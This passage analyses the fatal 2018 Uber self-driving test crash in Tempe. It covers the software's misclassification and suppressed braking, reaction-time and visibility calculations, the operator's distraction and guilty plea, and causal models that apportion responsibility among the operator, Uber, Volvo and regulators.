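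The software predicted an object's path from its classification and its tracking history, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. The classification determined the object's assumed goal. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would probably continue along it. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the history. An object classified as "other" had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. The software also did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road. It could predict that they would cross only from their movement, and only while it kept classifying them as pedestrians. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. As she walked steadily across the road, it registered a series of new objects that were either stationary or driving along the next lane.

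| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | 45 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an "other", stationary | Looking down |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, stationary | Looking down |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle, moving along the lane to the left | Looking down |
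| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches several times between vehicle and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, stationary | Looking down |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle, moving along the lane to the left | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | "Other", stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; registers an emergency and suppresses braking | Looking down |
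| About 1 | 43 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up at the road |
| 0.2 | 41 | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages because the operator has taken the wheel | Steers left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Some accounts give slightly different times because they use the NTSB's preliminary figures. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, for example, puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the need for emergency braking at 1.3 seconds before.

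Uber suppressed the braking deliberately because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. After detecting an emergency, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over in that time, but the car did not signal to her that the second had begun. If the danger remained afterward, the software braked hard only if it could avoid the collision within its own limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the operator as the "primary countermeasure" in such an emergency.

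Vasquez was looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, though accounts differ on what she was doing. She looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash, and seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds. The NTSB found that, over the whole trip, she was looking at the console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and occurred on the same stretch of road about 23 minutes before the crash.

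The police count was similar, at more than 200 downward glances in 22 minutes, according to KJZZ's *Police Report Faults Back-Up Driver In Deadly Autonomous Uber Crash* (2018). The police differed from the NTSB on the last glance. Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash ‘Avoidable,’ Driver’s Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck* reports that they calculated she was looking down for 5.2 of the last 5.7 seconds. That would mean she looked up half a second before impact, rather than the NTSB's full second.

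### How long an attentive driver had

The NTSB examined what an attentive driver could have done. Nothing blocked the view of Herzberg after the radar detected her about 350 feet ahead. But the car was then still finishing a long curve and had not yet cleared an overpass, and drivers in a curve seldom look outside their own lane, so the NTSB allowed that even an attentive driver might have missed her there. The car left the curve 3.9 seconds before impact, about 243 feet from the crash site. Herzberg had just entered the through lane to the car's left, where a driver scanning a straight road would normally look.

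Tempe police found that the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road surface, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. From this, the NTSB calculated that a driver could have stopped short of Herzberg by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection. It rounded these to "2 to 4 seconds" in which to notice her and respond.

Both calculations put the last chance to brake about 2 seconds before impact, since 3.9 − 1.9 = 2.0 and 5.6 − 3.5 = 2.1. A footnote gives 2.1 seconds as the time the car needed to stop from 44 mph. The NTSB seems to have subtracted that whole time from the time to impact. But the time to impact is measured for a car that doesn't brake, and such a car covers the same ground in half the time. With speed *v* at 64.5 feet per second (44 mph) and deceleration *a* at 29.6 feet per second squared (0.92 g):

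> Stopping distance = *v*²/2*a* = 64.5² ÷ 59.2 ≈ 70 feet
>
> Time an unbraked car takes to cover it = *v*/2*a* = 64.5 ÷ 59.2 ≈ 1.1 seconds

On this reconstruction, which is not a published correction, a driver could still have stopped the car by braking fully 1.1 seconds before impact. That leaves 2.8 seconds from the end of the curve to notice Herzberg and respond, or 2.7 if calculated from the NTSB's distance instead of its time. From the first detection, it leaves 4.3 to 4.5 seconds. Real brakes take a moment to reach full force, and if that force built up evenly over 0.3 seconds, the driver would have about 0.15 seconds less. Even so, the NTSB understated the time available by more than half a second, and its conclusion that an attentive operator could probably have avoided the crash is better supported than its own figures indicate.

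The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off during automated driving. Volvo simulated the crash with it on, assuming perfect sensors, and the brakes came on 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

Tempe police reasoned the same way. According to Phoenix New Times, they found that a driver who saw the pedestrian and braked would have given her another 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet. She needed only 2.1 feet to get past the car. At that walking speed, full braking as late as about 0.9 seconds before impact would have been enough if she kept walking. She may not have kept walking, since the video shows her turning to look at the car about a second before it hit her.

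Vasquez had to brake fully by about 1.1 seconds before impact to stop the car in time, or by about 0.9 seconds to let Herzberg get clear. By the NTSB's timeline, she looked up between those two moments. To let Herzberg get clear, she would have had to recognise what she saw and brake fully within about a tenth of a second.

The software did not brake because stopping would have required more deceleration than Uber allowed it. By the same formula, a stop at 1.2 seconds before impact required about 0.82 g, assuming the car would otherwise have held its speed. The car was slowing slightly for a planned right turn, so it was a little closer to Herzberg than that calculation assumes, and the true figure was nearer 0.86 g. Both figures are above the software's limit of 0.71 g but just within what the car could do. At 1.5 seconds, when the software planned to steer around an unknown object, a stop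 required only about 0.70 g.

Uber had also limited how quickly the software could increase braking, to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 0.71 g, and the car had less time than that before impact. If Uber had removed the one-second delay but kept this limit, the car would still have hit Herzberg at more than 30 mph.

### How far away Herzberg was visible

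All this assumes that a driver would have noticed Herzberg as the car left the curve. The first public evidence, the dashcam video, suggested otherwise, since she emerges from darkness, shoes first, about 2 seconds before impact. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car’s Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reported that Tempe's police chief, after watching it, speculated that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided her.

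The video made the street look darker than it was. Four nights after the crash, at the same hour, police put an officer in dark clothes at the edge of the road with a bicycle. Another officer drove the Uber car towards her at 5 mph and could see her from 637 feet short of the crash site. NTSB investigators who were present found the street much brighter than in the recording. In 2019, Wolf Technical Services, a consultancy working for the police, concluded that a driver with the minimum legal eyesight could have recognised a person crossing from 1,700 feet away, even without headlights, according to Phoenix New Times' *Road Lighting Was Ideal at Site of Fatal Uber Self-Driving Crash* (2019). The consultancy also determined that every street lamp was working on the night of the crash, whereas the NTSB reported that one of the six nearby was out when officers arrived.

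Neither distance converts directly into the time Vasquez had to act. A car at 45 mph takes about 26 seconds to cover 1,700 feet, and Herzberg had not begun to cross 26 seconds before the crash. The test driver was moving at walking pace and knew there would be a pedestrian. The tests show that there was enough light, but not when someone who wasn't expecting a pedestrian would have noticed one.

The police reconstruction used a much shorter distance. Police estimated that 85% of motorists could have seen Herzberg from 143 feet, which the car covered in about 2.2 seconds. Some careful drivers would not have seen her from that distance. Hyzer (2016), a forensic specialist, argues that drivers who look with reasonable care sometimes fail to see pedestrians in their path at night.

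### How quickly a supervisor responds

How late an operator could have noticed Herzberg and still stopped in time depends on the operator's response time, measured from when the hazard becomes noticeable to full braking. The table gives the longest response time that would have allowed the operator to stop in time under each assumption about visibility. The first two figures in the middle column are the NTSB's, and the others come from the same subtraction.

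| When a driver could first notice Herzberg | Subtracting the full stopping time | With constant deceleration |
|---|---|---|
| First radar detection, 5.6 seconds before impact | 3.5 seconds | 4.3 to 4.5 seconds |
| End of the curve, 3.9 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 2.7 to 2.8 seconds |
| Police estimate of 143 feet, about 2.2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Dashcam video, about 2 seconds | None | 0.9 seconds |

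A driver who responds within about 0.9 seconds can stop the car in time in every row of the last column, though only just in the bottom one. A driver who takes 3 seconds to respond can stop in time only by noticing Herzberg at the first opportunity.

Published estimates span almost that whole range. Equipment World's *Tempe Police* reports that detectives put Vasquez's reaction time at half a second and concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped 42 feet short. The constant-deceleration formula gives almost the same answer for a driver who sees Herzberg at 143 feet and reacts that quickly. The other police result, in which the car slows and Herzberg walks clear, fits a reaction time of about 1.5 seconds at 40 mph. At 44 mph, closer to the recorded speed, the same driver would have hit her. Popular Science's *The role of humans in self-driving cars is even more complicated* gives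 2.3 seconds as the average for a human driver. From 143 feet, such a driver would have hit Herzberg before braking.

Marc Green, a human-factors specialist and expert witness, has made the most detailed case that watching the road would not have helped. His four-part critique disputes the police reconstruction's findings on sight distance and reaction time. In *Death By Uber 1*, he calls the police tests misguided and the analyses "cookbook". He objects to the visibility estimate because Herzberg wore a dark top, approached from the side and pushed a dark bicycle with no side reflectors, in a place where drivers would not expect anyone to cross. He concludes that many ordinary drivers would have hit her.

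Green's more important objection, in *Death By Uber 3*, is that the police treated Vasquez as an ordinary driver. He argues that people who supervise automation respond more slowly than people who drive, and cites a simulator study by Merat and Jamson. In the most relevant test, another vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before entering the participant's lane. Manual drivers responded in about 0.9 seconds and supervisors in about 2.4.

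With the corrected 2.7 seconds, a supervisor who took 2.4 seconds to respond from the end of the curve would have stopped with about 0.3 seconds to spare, or half that if braking force built up slowly. With the NTSB's 1.9 seconds, the same supervisor would have hit Herzberg, and Green's evidence would undermine the board's finding. The 2.4-second simulator figure therefore supports Green's conclusion only if Herzberg became noticeable later than the NTSB thought or supervisors respond more slowly on the road than in a simulator.

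Green argues for both, noting that people in experiments know they are being watched and that Merat and Jamson's session lasted only 40 minutes. Much also depends on how reliable the automation has seemed. Green describes a simulator experiment by Fu and colleagues in which the automation at first missed some crossing pedestrians, and supervisors stayed alert and braked in time. In a second set of trials, it detected every pedestrian except the last, whom most of the supervised cars hit. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, reports a more recent Macquarie University study that found an effect in the same direction. People using automated driving were slower to recognise hazards than active drivers and overestimated their readiness to respond.

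About 19 minutes before the crash, the software sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and Vasquez took control 3 seconds later. That is longer than the 2.7 seconds available from the end of the curve, but she had no reason to hurry in a routine handover, as she would have with a person in the road. When she looked up at Herzberg, she began steering within a second. Uber also required operators to keep their hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, which should shorten the response of anyone who does so.

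Green goes too far in *Death By Uber 4* when he concludes from this uncertainty that looking away "had no effect on the outcome". In the third part of the series, he accepts that Vasquez would have had a better chance of avoiding the collision if she had been looking, though he thinks the chance would still have been very low. His claim that a pedestrian there was wholly unexpected is also doubtful, because Uber trained its operators with dummies representing jaywalkers, and Vasquez and others told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers.

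Green's argument is stronger when he separates what was humanly possible from what was humanly probable. Most of his evidence comes from the NTSB's report, which states that people are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures and detect failures less often when failures are rare. Green thinks this contradicts the board's decision to name the operator's inattention as the probable cause. He suspects that the board picked the human failure closest in time to the crash, and objects that by this test it should also have picked the software, which had failed just as recently. But the board's findings are consistent, because one concerns what an attentive person could have done and the other concerns how likely someone in the operator's position was to be attentive.

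### The operator's model

A model of the last six seconds, built the same way as the nurse model, needs only one agent, the operator. It is a reconstruction, not a published result. At each step she can look at the road or the console, and she can brake or leave the car alone. Looking at the road corresponds to the nurse measuring the flow.

The model also needs at least three possible situations on the road:

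- The road is clear.
- Someone is crossing and the software will stop for them.
- Someone is crossing and the software will not stop.

While Vasquez looked at the console, she could not have told the three cases apart, because the car made no sound until 0.2 seconds before impact. Her last view of the road would not have helped her do so either, because when she looked down, Herzberg was only 7 or 8 feet from the median and about 375 feet ahead, beyond the overpass.

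If the harm is defined simply as the car hitting a pedestrian, braking at 6 seconds without looking up would prevent it in all three situations. Under the model, the operator would then have informed ability because of a plan that no sane operator would follow. Blind emergency stops are also dangerous. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode, 25 were rear-end collisions in which another vehicle hit the Uber car. A hard stop on an empty road should therefore count as a failure in the model. Looking then matters, because to brake only if someone is there, she has to know whether anyone is.

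Six seconds before impact, such a plan was available to Vasquez. She could watch the road and take over if somebody was crossing. This works in all three situations if she would have noticed Herzberg by the end of the curve and braked within about 2.7 seconds. She could even have glanced down first, as long as she was looking at the road by 3.5 seconds before impact if her response time was 2.4 seconds, or by 2.0 seconds before impact if it was 0.9 seconds. Her informed ability therefore ended somewhere between 3.5 and 2.0 seconds before impact, at least a second before full braking would have stopped being enough.

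One second before impact, Vasquez looked up and could see Herzberg, but it was too late for anything she did to save her. This was the reverse of the nurse's position at time 1, when she could still have saved her patient but did not know how. If Vasquez had braked fully half a second before impact, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 30 mph instead of 39. Whether this counts as preventing the harm depends on whether the harm is the collision or the death, and the model would need probabilities to deal with the death.

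Another modelling choice is whether an unnecessary takeover counts as a failure. This matters because an operator who sees somebody crossing can't tell the second situation from the third without knowing whether the car will brake by itself. The NTSB notes that Uber expected operators to intervene only when a collision was truly imminent, so suppose that an unnecessary takeover does count as a failure. Within its limits on braking, the software had to begin about 2.1 seconds before impact to stop in time. An operator who knew those limits perfectly, and waited until the software could no longer stop in time, would have had about one second left to start braking. An alert manual driver might just manage that, but a supervisor who needs 2.4 seconds would have no informed ability at any point.

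That version seems too strict. Uber's tablet had a button for recording takeovers in non-hazardous situations, so the company evidently allowed for them. But the conflict is real for anyone supervising a machine that usually responds correctly, because waiting to see whether it will do so uses up the time available to act.

Green argues that a watchful operator might have missed Herzberg or reacted too late. If so, no plan was certain to work, and in the model Vasquez lacked informed ability even at 6 seconds. That alone would not excuse her, because watching the road could still meet De Giacomo and colleagues' test for inexcusable responsibility, which does not require certainty. Green's stronger claim, that looking away had no effect on the outcome, would excuse her under nearly every definition, because looking away would then not even be a but-for cause of Herzberg's death.

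The assumption in the model that most favors the prosecution is that Vasquez could choose to "watch the road" at each step. That is reasonable for any one step, but Uber needed her to watch continuously, and the car had been on public roads for 39 minutes. Green cites a simulator study by Missy Cummings in which the average driver on a dull four-lane road began to lose attention after about 20 minutes, and some after eight. A person may be able to look up at any given moment of a trip but unable to keep watching throughout it. Bangor University's *Human safety drivers in Uber robotaxis could lose skills* traces the problem to a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, *Ironies of Automation*, and raises it again about the safety drivers in the robotaxi service that Uber launched in September 2026.

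## Tempe: the earlier decisions, the guilty plea and the published models

When Vasquez joined Uber's self-driving division in June 2017, each test car carried two operators. One sat at the wheel and watched the road. The other, called the event tagger, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. That autumn Uber replaced the laptop with a tablet on the dashboard and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which let it run more cars. Vasquez had begun training as a tagger and switched to the solo role on 25 October. We can use a model that starts in 2017 to examine whether Uber should have made this change, but not one that starts six seconds before impact, because by then the change had already been made.

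### Who could have changed the outcome

The NTSB documented most of the decisions that left Herzberg's safety dependent on one person's attention.

| Decision | Who made it | What they knew |
|---|---|---|
| One operator per car instead of two | Uber, September to October 2017 | The remaining operator would have to look at the tablet as well as the road |
| Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking off in automated mode | Uber, with Volvo's help | The two sets of radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not rank competing commands |
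| Software that did not expect people to cross outside crosswalks | Uber | Jaywalkers were common enough for Uber to train its operators to look for them |
| No alert while the software suppressed braking | Uber | The operator was the main safeguard during that second |
| Rare checks of the cabin videos | Uber | Between April 2017 and February 2018, such checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy |
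| No application process for tests with a person in the car | Arizona | Very little, since it asked these companies for no safety plan |
| A phone in the centre console | Vasquez, about 15 minutes before the drive | Uber could dismiss operators for using a phone at the wheel |

Uber retrained nine of the 18 operators and fired the other nine. Nobody can tell whether 18 was a large share of those checked, because the company kept records only when a check found a violation. It usually reviewed videos only after someone reported a possible infraction. Nobody had reported Vasquez, and the NTSB found no evidence that Uber had examined her videos before the crash. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

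Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving test operation, sent a broader warning to executives and company lawyers. He wrote that the cars were often in accidents and that some operators seemed poorly trained. The news site The Information published his email in December 2018.

Some of these decisions affected Herzberg's chances of survival much more than others. The best evidence concerns Volvo's emergency braking, which avoided hitting her in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations. The simulations varied her walking speed and crossing angle, based on the car's videos. Thatcham Research, a British test laboratory, got a similar result on a closed course with the same model of car and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

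Volvo's system would also have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact, leaving Vasquez about 1.4 seconds to respond and still stop in time. That is enough time for the manual drivers in Merat and Jamson's simulator, but too little for the supervisors.

Uber could not have just left Volvo's system on, because of the radar and braking conflicts, but these were solvable. After the crash, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for competing brake commands, and both systems were running together when testing resumed in December 2018. Uber also rewrote the software to allow for jaywalkers and to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changed. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and began braking in time to avoid her.

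The software gave no alert when it recognised the emergency, but an alert then would almost certainly have made no difference. Vasquez would have had 0.1 seconds to brake fully and stop short of Herzberg, or about 0.3 seconds to slow enough for her to walk clear, and nobody responds that quickly. Suppressing braking without telling the operator was still a dangerous design.

It is harder to say what a second operator would have done. If, for illustration, this person had looked away from the road 34% of the time, as Vasquez did, and independently of her, both would have been looking away about 12% of the time. The real figure could be higher, because the second operator also had a screen to watch, or lower, because few people would spend a third of a trip looking at a phone with a colleague beside them. The NTSB made a similar point when it described the second operator as a reminder of the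 first one's duties.

More video checks would have helped only if Vasquez had used a phone on earlier trips, or if the chance of being checked had deterred her. Live monitoring would more likely have helped. Uber's later cameras sound a chime and notify a supervisor when an operator looks away for several seconds. These would have reacted to her 26.5-second glance earlier in the trip, and probably to several other glances before the last one.

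### Charges and plea

The NTSB listed among the causes the operator's inattention, Uber's failings, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. Only the operator was convicted. According to Ryan and colleagues, prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. Uber also settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability, and Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed chance to test who is liable in civil law for such accidents.

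Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Phoenix New Times describes an 83-page motion in which her lawyers objected that the grand jury had not heard about Uber's unsafe practices, the NTSB's concerns about them, or a whistleblower who had spoken to a Tempe detective. She pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, before the case reached trial, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

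Oddly, endangerment is a lesser offence than negligent homicide but requires a guiltier state of mind. Negligent homicide requires only criminal negligence, whereas FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 13. Criminal Code § 13-1201. Endangerment; classification* defines endangerment as recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Under the Arizona Legislature's *13-105. Definitions*, recklessness means that the person was aware of the risk. The charge and the plea are still compatible, because proof of recklessness also satisfies a requirement of negligence under FindLaw's *Arizona Revised Statutes Title 13. Criminal Code § 13-202*.

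Vasquez's guilty plea to endangerment left open whether she could have prevented the crash, because endangerment requires only that she created a risk. To convict her of negligent homicide, a jury would have had to find that her conduct caused Herzberg's death, and the defence could have called experts to argue, as Green does, that an attentive operator would also have hit Herzberg. The plea is also weak evidence of what Vasquez was thinking, since defendants often accept a charge that fits imperfectly to avoid the chance of prison.

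The conviction was "undesignated", meaning the court could later classify it as a felony or a misdemeanour. Until then, Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) treated it as a misdemeanour for most purposes but as a felony for a few, including her right to own a gun. The order also required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses.

Her probation was due to end in late July 2026. Arizona law, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires the court to designate such an offence a misdemeanour once the defendant has met the conditions of probation and is discharged. Unpaid fees do not necessarily prevent this, but a defendant who still owes restitution to a victim cannot rely on the rule. By early December 2026, no news outlet appears to have reported a discharge or a designation, so the final status of the conviction is unclear.

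### The two accounts of the phones

Police concluded that Vasquez had been watching a television talent show and that it had distracted her, as Sperling (2018) reported in *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu*. Streaming records show that her account played a show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., from about three minutes before the car reached a public road until about a minute after the crash.

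Her lawyers said that she was only listening to the programme, through the car's Bluetooth connection, and that Uber allowed this. ABC15's *Defense claims woman falsely charged for Uber crash* reports their claim that she was looking at a different device, her work phone, to follow work-related chat messages.

The streaming records fit both accounts, because they show that a programme was playing, not whether anybody was watching it. The cabin camera footage doesn't settle the matter either, because it shows Vasquez putting a phone in the bottom of the console, where the phone was out of view. Her first account matches neither version. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse, her work phone was on the passenger seat, and she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log shows that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. If she was reading messages on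 the work phone, it was probably in the console rather than on the seat, since she was looking towards the console.

In both versions, she had the same information about the road and the same opportunity to look up. They differ in what she probably understood about the risk and in what Uber did.

If she was watching a show, she was breaking a company rule for her own entertainment, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch video. She had encountered jaywalkers before and had trained for them, so it would be hard to believe that she never thought of the danger. This supports a finding of recklessness, though many safe trips might have convinced her that the danger was small.

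Reading work messages could be just as dangerous, but she might have thought that Uber had accepted the risk on her behalf. If the company expected operators to follow the chat while the car was moving, it had given her two tasks that competed for her visual attention, and it knew or should have known that operators were looking away. What Uber told operators about their work phones therefore matters most. Its written policy banned phone use, and she had some safe opportunities to read because the car stood still for 7.5 of its 39 minutes on public roads. But Uber could still have depended on operators to read messages while the car was moving, despite the written ban.

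### Structural causal models

Two groups of researchers have published models of the crash. Kacianka (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, a paper written with Alexander Pretschner, uses structural equations to compare ways of sharing control of a car. The model has seven variables, each either true or false:

- *U*: Uber influences the software or the emergency brake.
- *V*: Volvo has enabled the emergency brake.
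- *D*: the operator tries to change the car's course.
- *S*: the software tries to change it.
- *E*: the emergency brake tries to change it.
- *T*: the car takes evasive action.
- *P*: the car hits the pedestrian.

In the design closest to the real car, the operator can take over at any time. With ∨ for "or", the equations are:

> *E* = *V* if *U* is false, and *E* = false if *U* is true
>
> *S* = *U*
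>
> *T* = *S* ∨ *E* ∨ *D*
>
> *P* = ¬*T*

The other two designs change how the operator's input reaches the car.

| Design | Software | Evasive action | Can the operator's choice affect the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator can take over | *S* = *U* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* ∨ *D* | Yes |
| Operator's input passes through the software | *S* = *U* ∨ *D* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* | Yes |
| Operator has no influence | *S* = *U* | *T* = *S* ∨ *E* | No |

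To find causes after a crash, the analyst sets the model's variables to match what happened and then changes one value at a time. Kacianka and Pretschner set *U*, *V* and *D* to false, which makes *S*, *E* and *T* false, and the car hits the pedestrian. Changing *U* to true makes *S* and *T* true and prevents the collision, so Uber is a cause. Changing *D* to true also prevents the collision in the first design. It has no effect in the third, so the operator there cannot be a cause and therefore cannot be accountable.

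Accountability in their scheme requires, besides causation, a person or company that can be asked for an explanation and someone entitled to ask. It is clearest in the third design, because only Uber is left to answer for a crash. They add that the other designs might appeal to a manufacturer because a human in the loop blurs its own accountability.

However, the equations cannot represent what happened in Tempe, because *U* stands for two separate decisions. Uber switched off Volvo's braking, and its own software did not avoid Herzberg. In the model, switching off the brake means setting *U* to true, which also makes the software take evasive action and prevents the crash. Only one combination produces a crash, and in it Volvo had not enabled its brake. Volvo would then be a cause as well, because changing *V* would prevent the crash.

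A small repair, which is a reconstruction and not part of the paper, separates them. Let *B* mean that Uber leaves Volvo's brake on, and let *S* vary independently. The brake now works only if Volvo has enabled it and Uber has left it on:

> *E* = *V* ∧ *B*
>
> *T* = *S* ∨ *E* ∨ *D*

Here ∧ means "and". In the actual crash *V* was true and *B*, *S* and *D* were false. Making any of those three true prevents the collision, but the collision still happens if *V* is false. The software's failure, Uber's decision about the brake and the operator's failure to act are therefore all but-for causes, and Volvo's enabling of the brake is not. Each of the three causes has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's scale, so the measure does not rank them. The repaired model still leaves out Volvo's earlier agreement to let Uber's system switch the brake off.

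The more serious omission is time. Kacianka and Pretschner point out that they do not model one event forestalling another, and that the order of events can greatly change a causal model. Timing matters in Tempe because Vasquez did try to change the car's course, but only 0.02 seconds before impact. Read literally, *D* is then true, and the model implies that there was no crash. *D* has to mean "tries in time", and deciding what counts as in time requires all the evidence about braking and visibility that the model leaves out. The model also has no variable for what Vasquez could see, so its conclusions about her would be the same if Herzberg had been invisible.

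### The York responsibility model

Ryan and colleagues, most of them computer scientists at the University of York, start from people's roles. Their basic statement has the form "actor A is responsible for occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Analysts draw a diagram linking the actors, their tasks and the resources that pass between them, such as a collision warning. They then test each task against guidewords for what might go wrong: insufficient, misassigned, overloaded, duplicated, missing, late or incorrect. After an accident they redraw the diagram, marking where a role became a causal contribution or a moral or legal responsibility.

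For Tempe, the redrawn diagram includes a "late" warning from the software and "insufficient" risk analysis by Uber. The accompanying table sets the NTSB's findings beside the legal outcome. These are its main entries:

| Finding | Actor | Legal duty | Causal contribution | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Operator | Yes | Yes | Guilty plea to endangerment |
| Little monitoring of operators | Uber | None | Yes | Not tested |
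| Poor risk analysis | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Volvo's braking off | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Weak safety culture | Uber | None known | Yes | Not tested |
| Crossing the road | Pedestrian | Broken | Yes | None |
| Little government oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | Yes | None |

Ryan and colleagues conclude that other actors' shortcomings shifted the burden of risk onto the operator. The table supports this and shows that legal liability poorly matched causal contribution. Four of the seven entries concern Uber, and no court tested any of them.

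Ryan and colleagues' moral verdicts are less convincing. They hold Uber morally responsible for its weak safety culture but only causally responsible for its poor risk analysis, because commercial pressure may have made that failure less than voluntary. Such pressure might excuse an engineer who was afraid to speak up, but it is a poor excuse for the company, which decided how much of it to pass on to its staff. They make no similar allowance for the operator, although people are known to perform her task badly. They admit that such judgements may be highly subjective and leave the criteria for future work.

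The choice of guideword can also change who is blamed. The operator's monitoring is labelled "insufficient", which points to her performance. "Overloaded" or "misassigned" would describe the same lapse but point to whoever gave her the task.

This model can describe a warning as "late", but not how late it was. The paper argues that a more prompt warning would have given the operator more time to intervene. That is true only if the software had recognised the danger much sooner, because a warning at the moment it detected the emergency would have been useless. The diagram also shows who depended on whose work, but not what each person knew, so it cannot distinguish a manager who had seen the 18 phone violations from one who had not.

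### Operator and company from 2017 onwards

Adding time and knowledge to the longer story gives a different result from either published model. The analysis is again a reconstruction, a search for options that each party could have chosen within its role and that would have improved Herzberg's chances.

| Start of the model | Vasquez | Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Six seconds before impact | Could watch the road | Had no decision left to make |
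| When she put the phone in the console | Could also put it away | Could still send a second operator |
| Autumn 2017 | Had little more she could do | Could also keep two operators in every car, monitor them, and wait to test until Volvo's braking worked alongside its own |

An even earlier start, in August 2015, would bring in Arizona's governor, whose executive order allowed such testing without requiring companies to apply.

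The earlier start weakens one excuse for Vasquez. She may have been unable to keep her attention on a dull road for 39 minutes, but putting a phone out of reach takes only a moment and no vigilance. Philosophers trace culpable ignorance to earlier choices of this kind. Putting the phone away would not have guaranteed that she saw Herzberg, since people also daydream, so that decision alone did not give her informed ability. But it was at least as good as leaving the phone in view, whatever happened on the road, which is what De Giacomo and colleagues' test for inexcusable responsibility requires. If she needed the work phone for her job, putting it away had a drawback, though she could still have read it only at red lights.

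If the harm is a pedestrian's death, and we assume Uber was going to test on public roads, then Uber had no informed ability either. Two operators can both miss someone, and Volvo's braking did not prevent a collision in every simulation. Only keeping the cars off the road was certain to prevent the death. Ruling that out as unrealistic is less reasonable than ruling out the nurse calling in sick, because Uber kept its cars off public roads for nine months after the crash.

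A definition that requires certainty therefore favours whoever acted earliest, because the further a decision is from the harm, the more can happen in between and the less the decision can guarantee. Informed ability is a good test of what someone could do in the last few seconds but a poor test of how a company managed risk.

De Giacomo and colleagues' test also applies to earlier decisions, such as Uber's decision not to wait until its system and Volvo's could run together. Volvo's simulation suggests that waiting would very probably have saved Herzberg, and it is difficult to think of a situation in which the extra braking would have left a pedestrian worse off. On those assumptions, Uber was inexcusably responsible from 2017. The case based on the second operator is weaker, because nobody can show that this person would have seen her.

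Probability strengthens the case against Uber. Each time Vasquez looked down, the chance that someone was about to step in front of the car was tiny. But Uber was deciding for a fleet that had 254 operators in Tempe alone and had covered this one route about 50,000 times. Over that many trips, Uber could be almost certain that some operator would look at a phone and fairly confident that someone would cross outside a crosswalk, and sooner or later the two would happen at the same time.

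Uber's engineers knew that the software would not brake hard in some emergencies and would rely on the operator instead. The managers who checked videos knew that operators used phones. Together they had distributed knowledge that the last safeguard was unreliable, but the NTSB does not establish that any one person knew both facts. Having only part of the information excused the nurse and the technician, because neither had a reason to call the other. But a company that tests dangerous machines has every reason to bring such facts together, and this was nobody's main job at Uber. Its head of operations was also its safety manager and had no experience in safety management.

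Arizona's definitions of negligence and recklessness could in principle cover Uber too, because the criminal code counts corporations as persons where the context requires it. A prosecutor would still have had to prove the company's state of mind, which is hard when knowledge is scattered among employees. That difficulty may explain why the person with the fewest options was the only one convicted, but anyone calling the decision to clear Uber a mistake would first have to weigh the prosecutors' reasons for it.

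The plea fits the analysis of Vasquez fairly well, because both concern a risk she could have reduced. Whether she was watching the show or reading messages that Uber expected her to read, she looked away when she could have looked at the road. The fit is closer if she was watching the show. If she was reading messages, it is less clear that she consciously took an unjustifiable risk, and Uber's share of the responsibility is larger.

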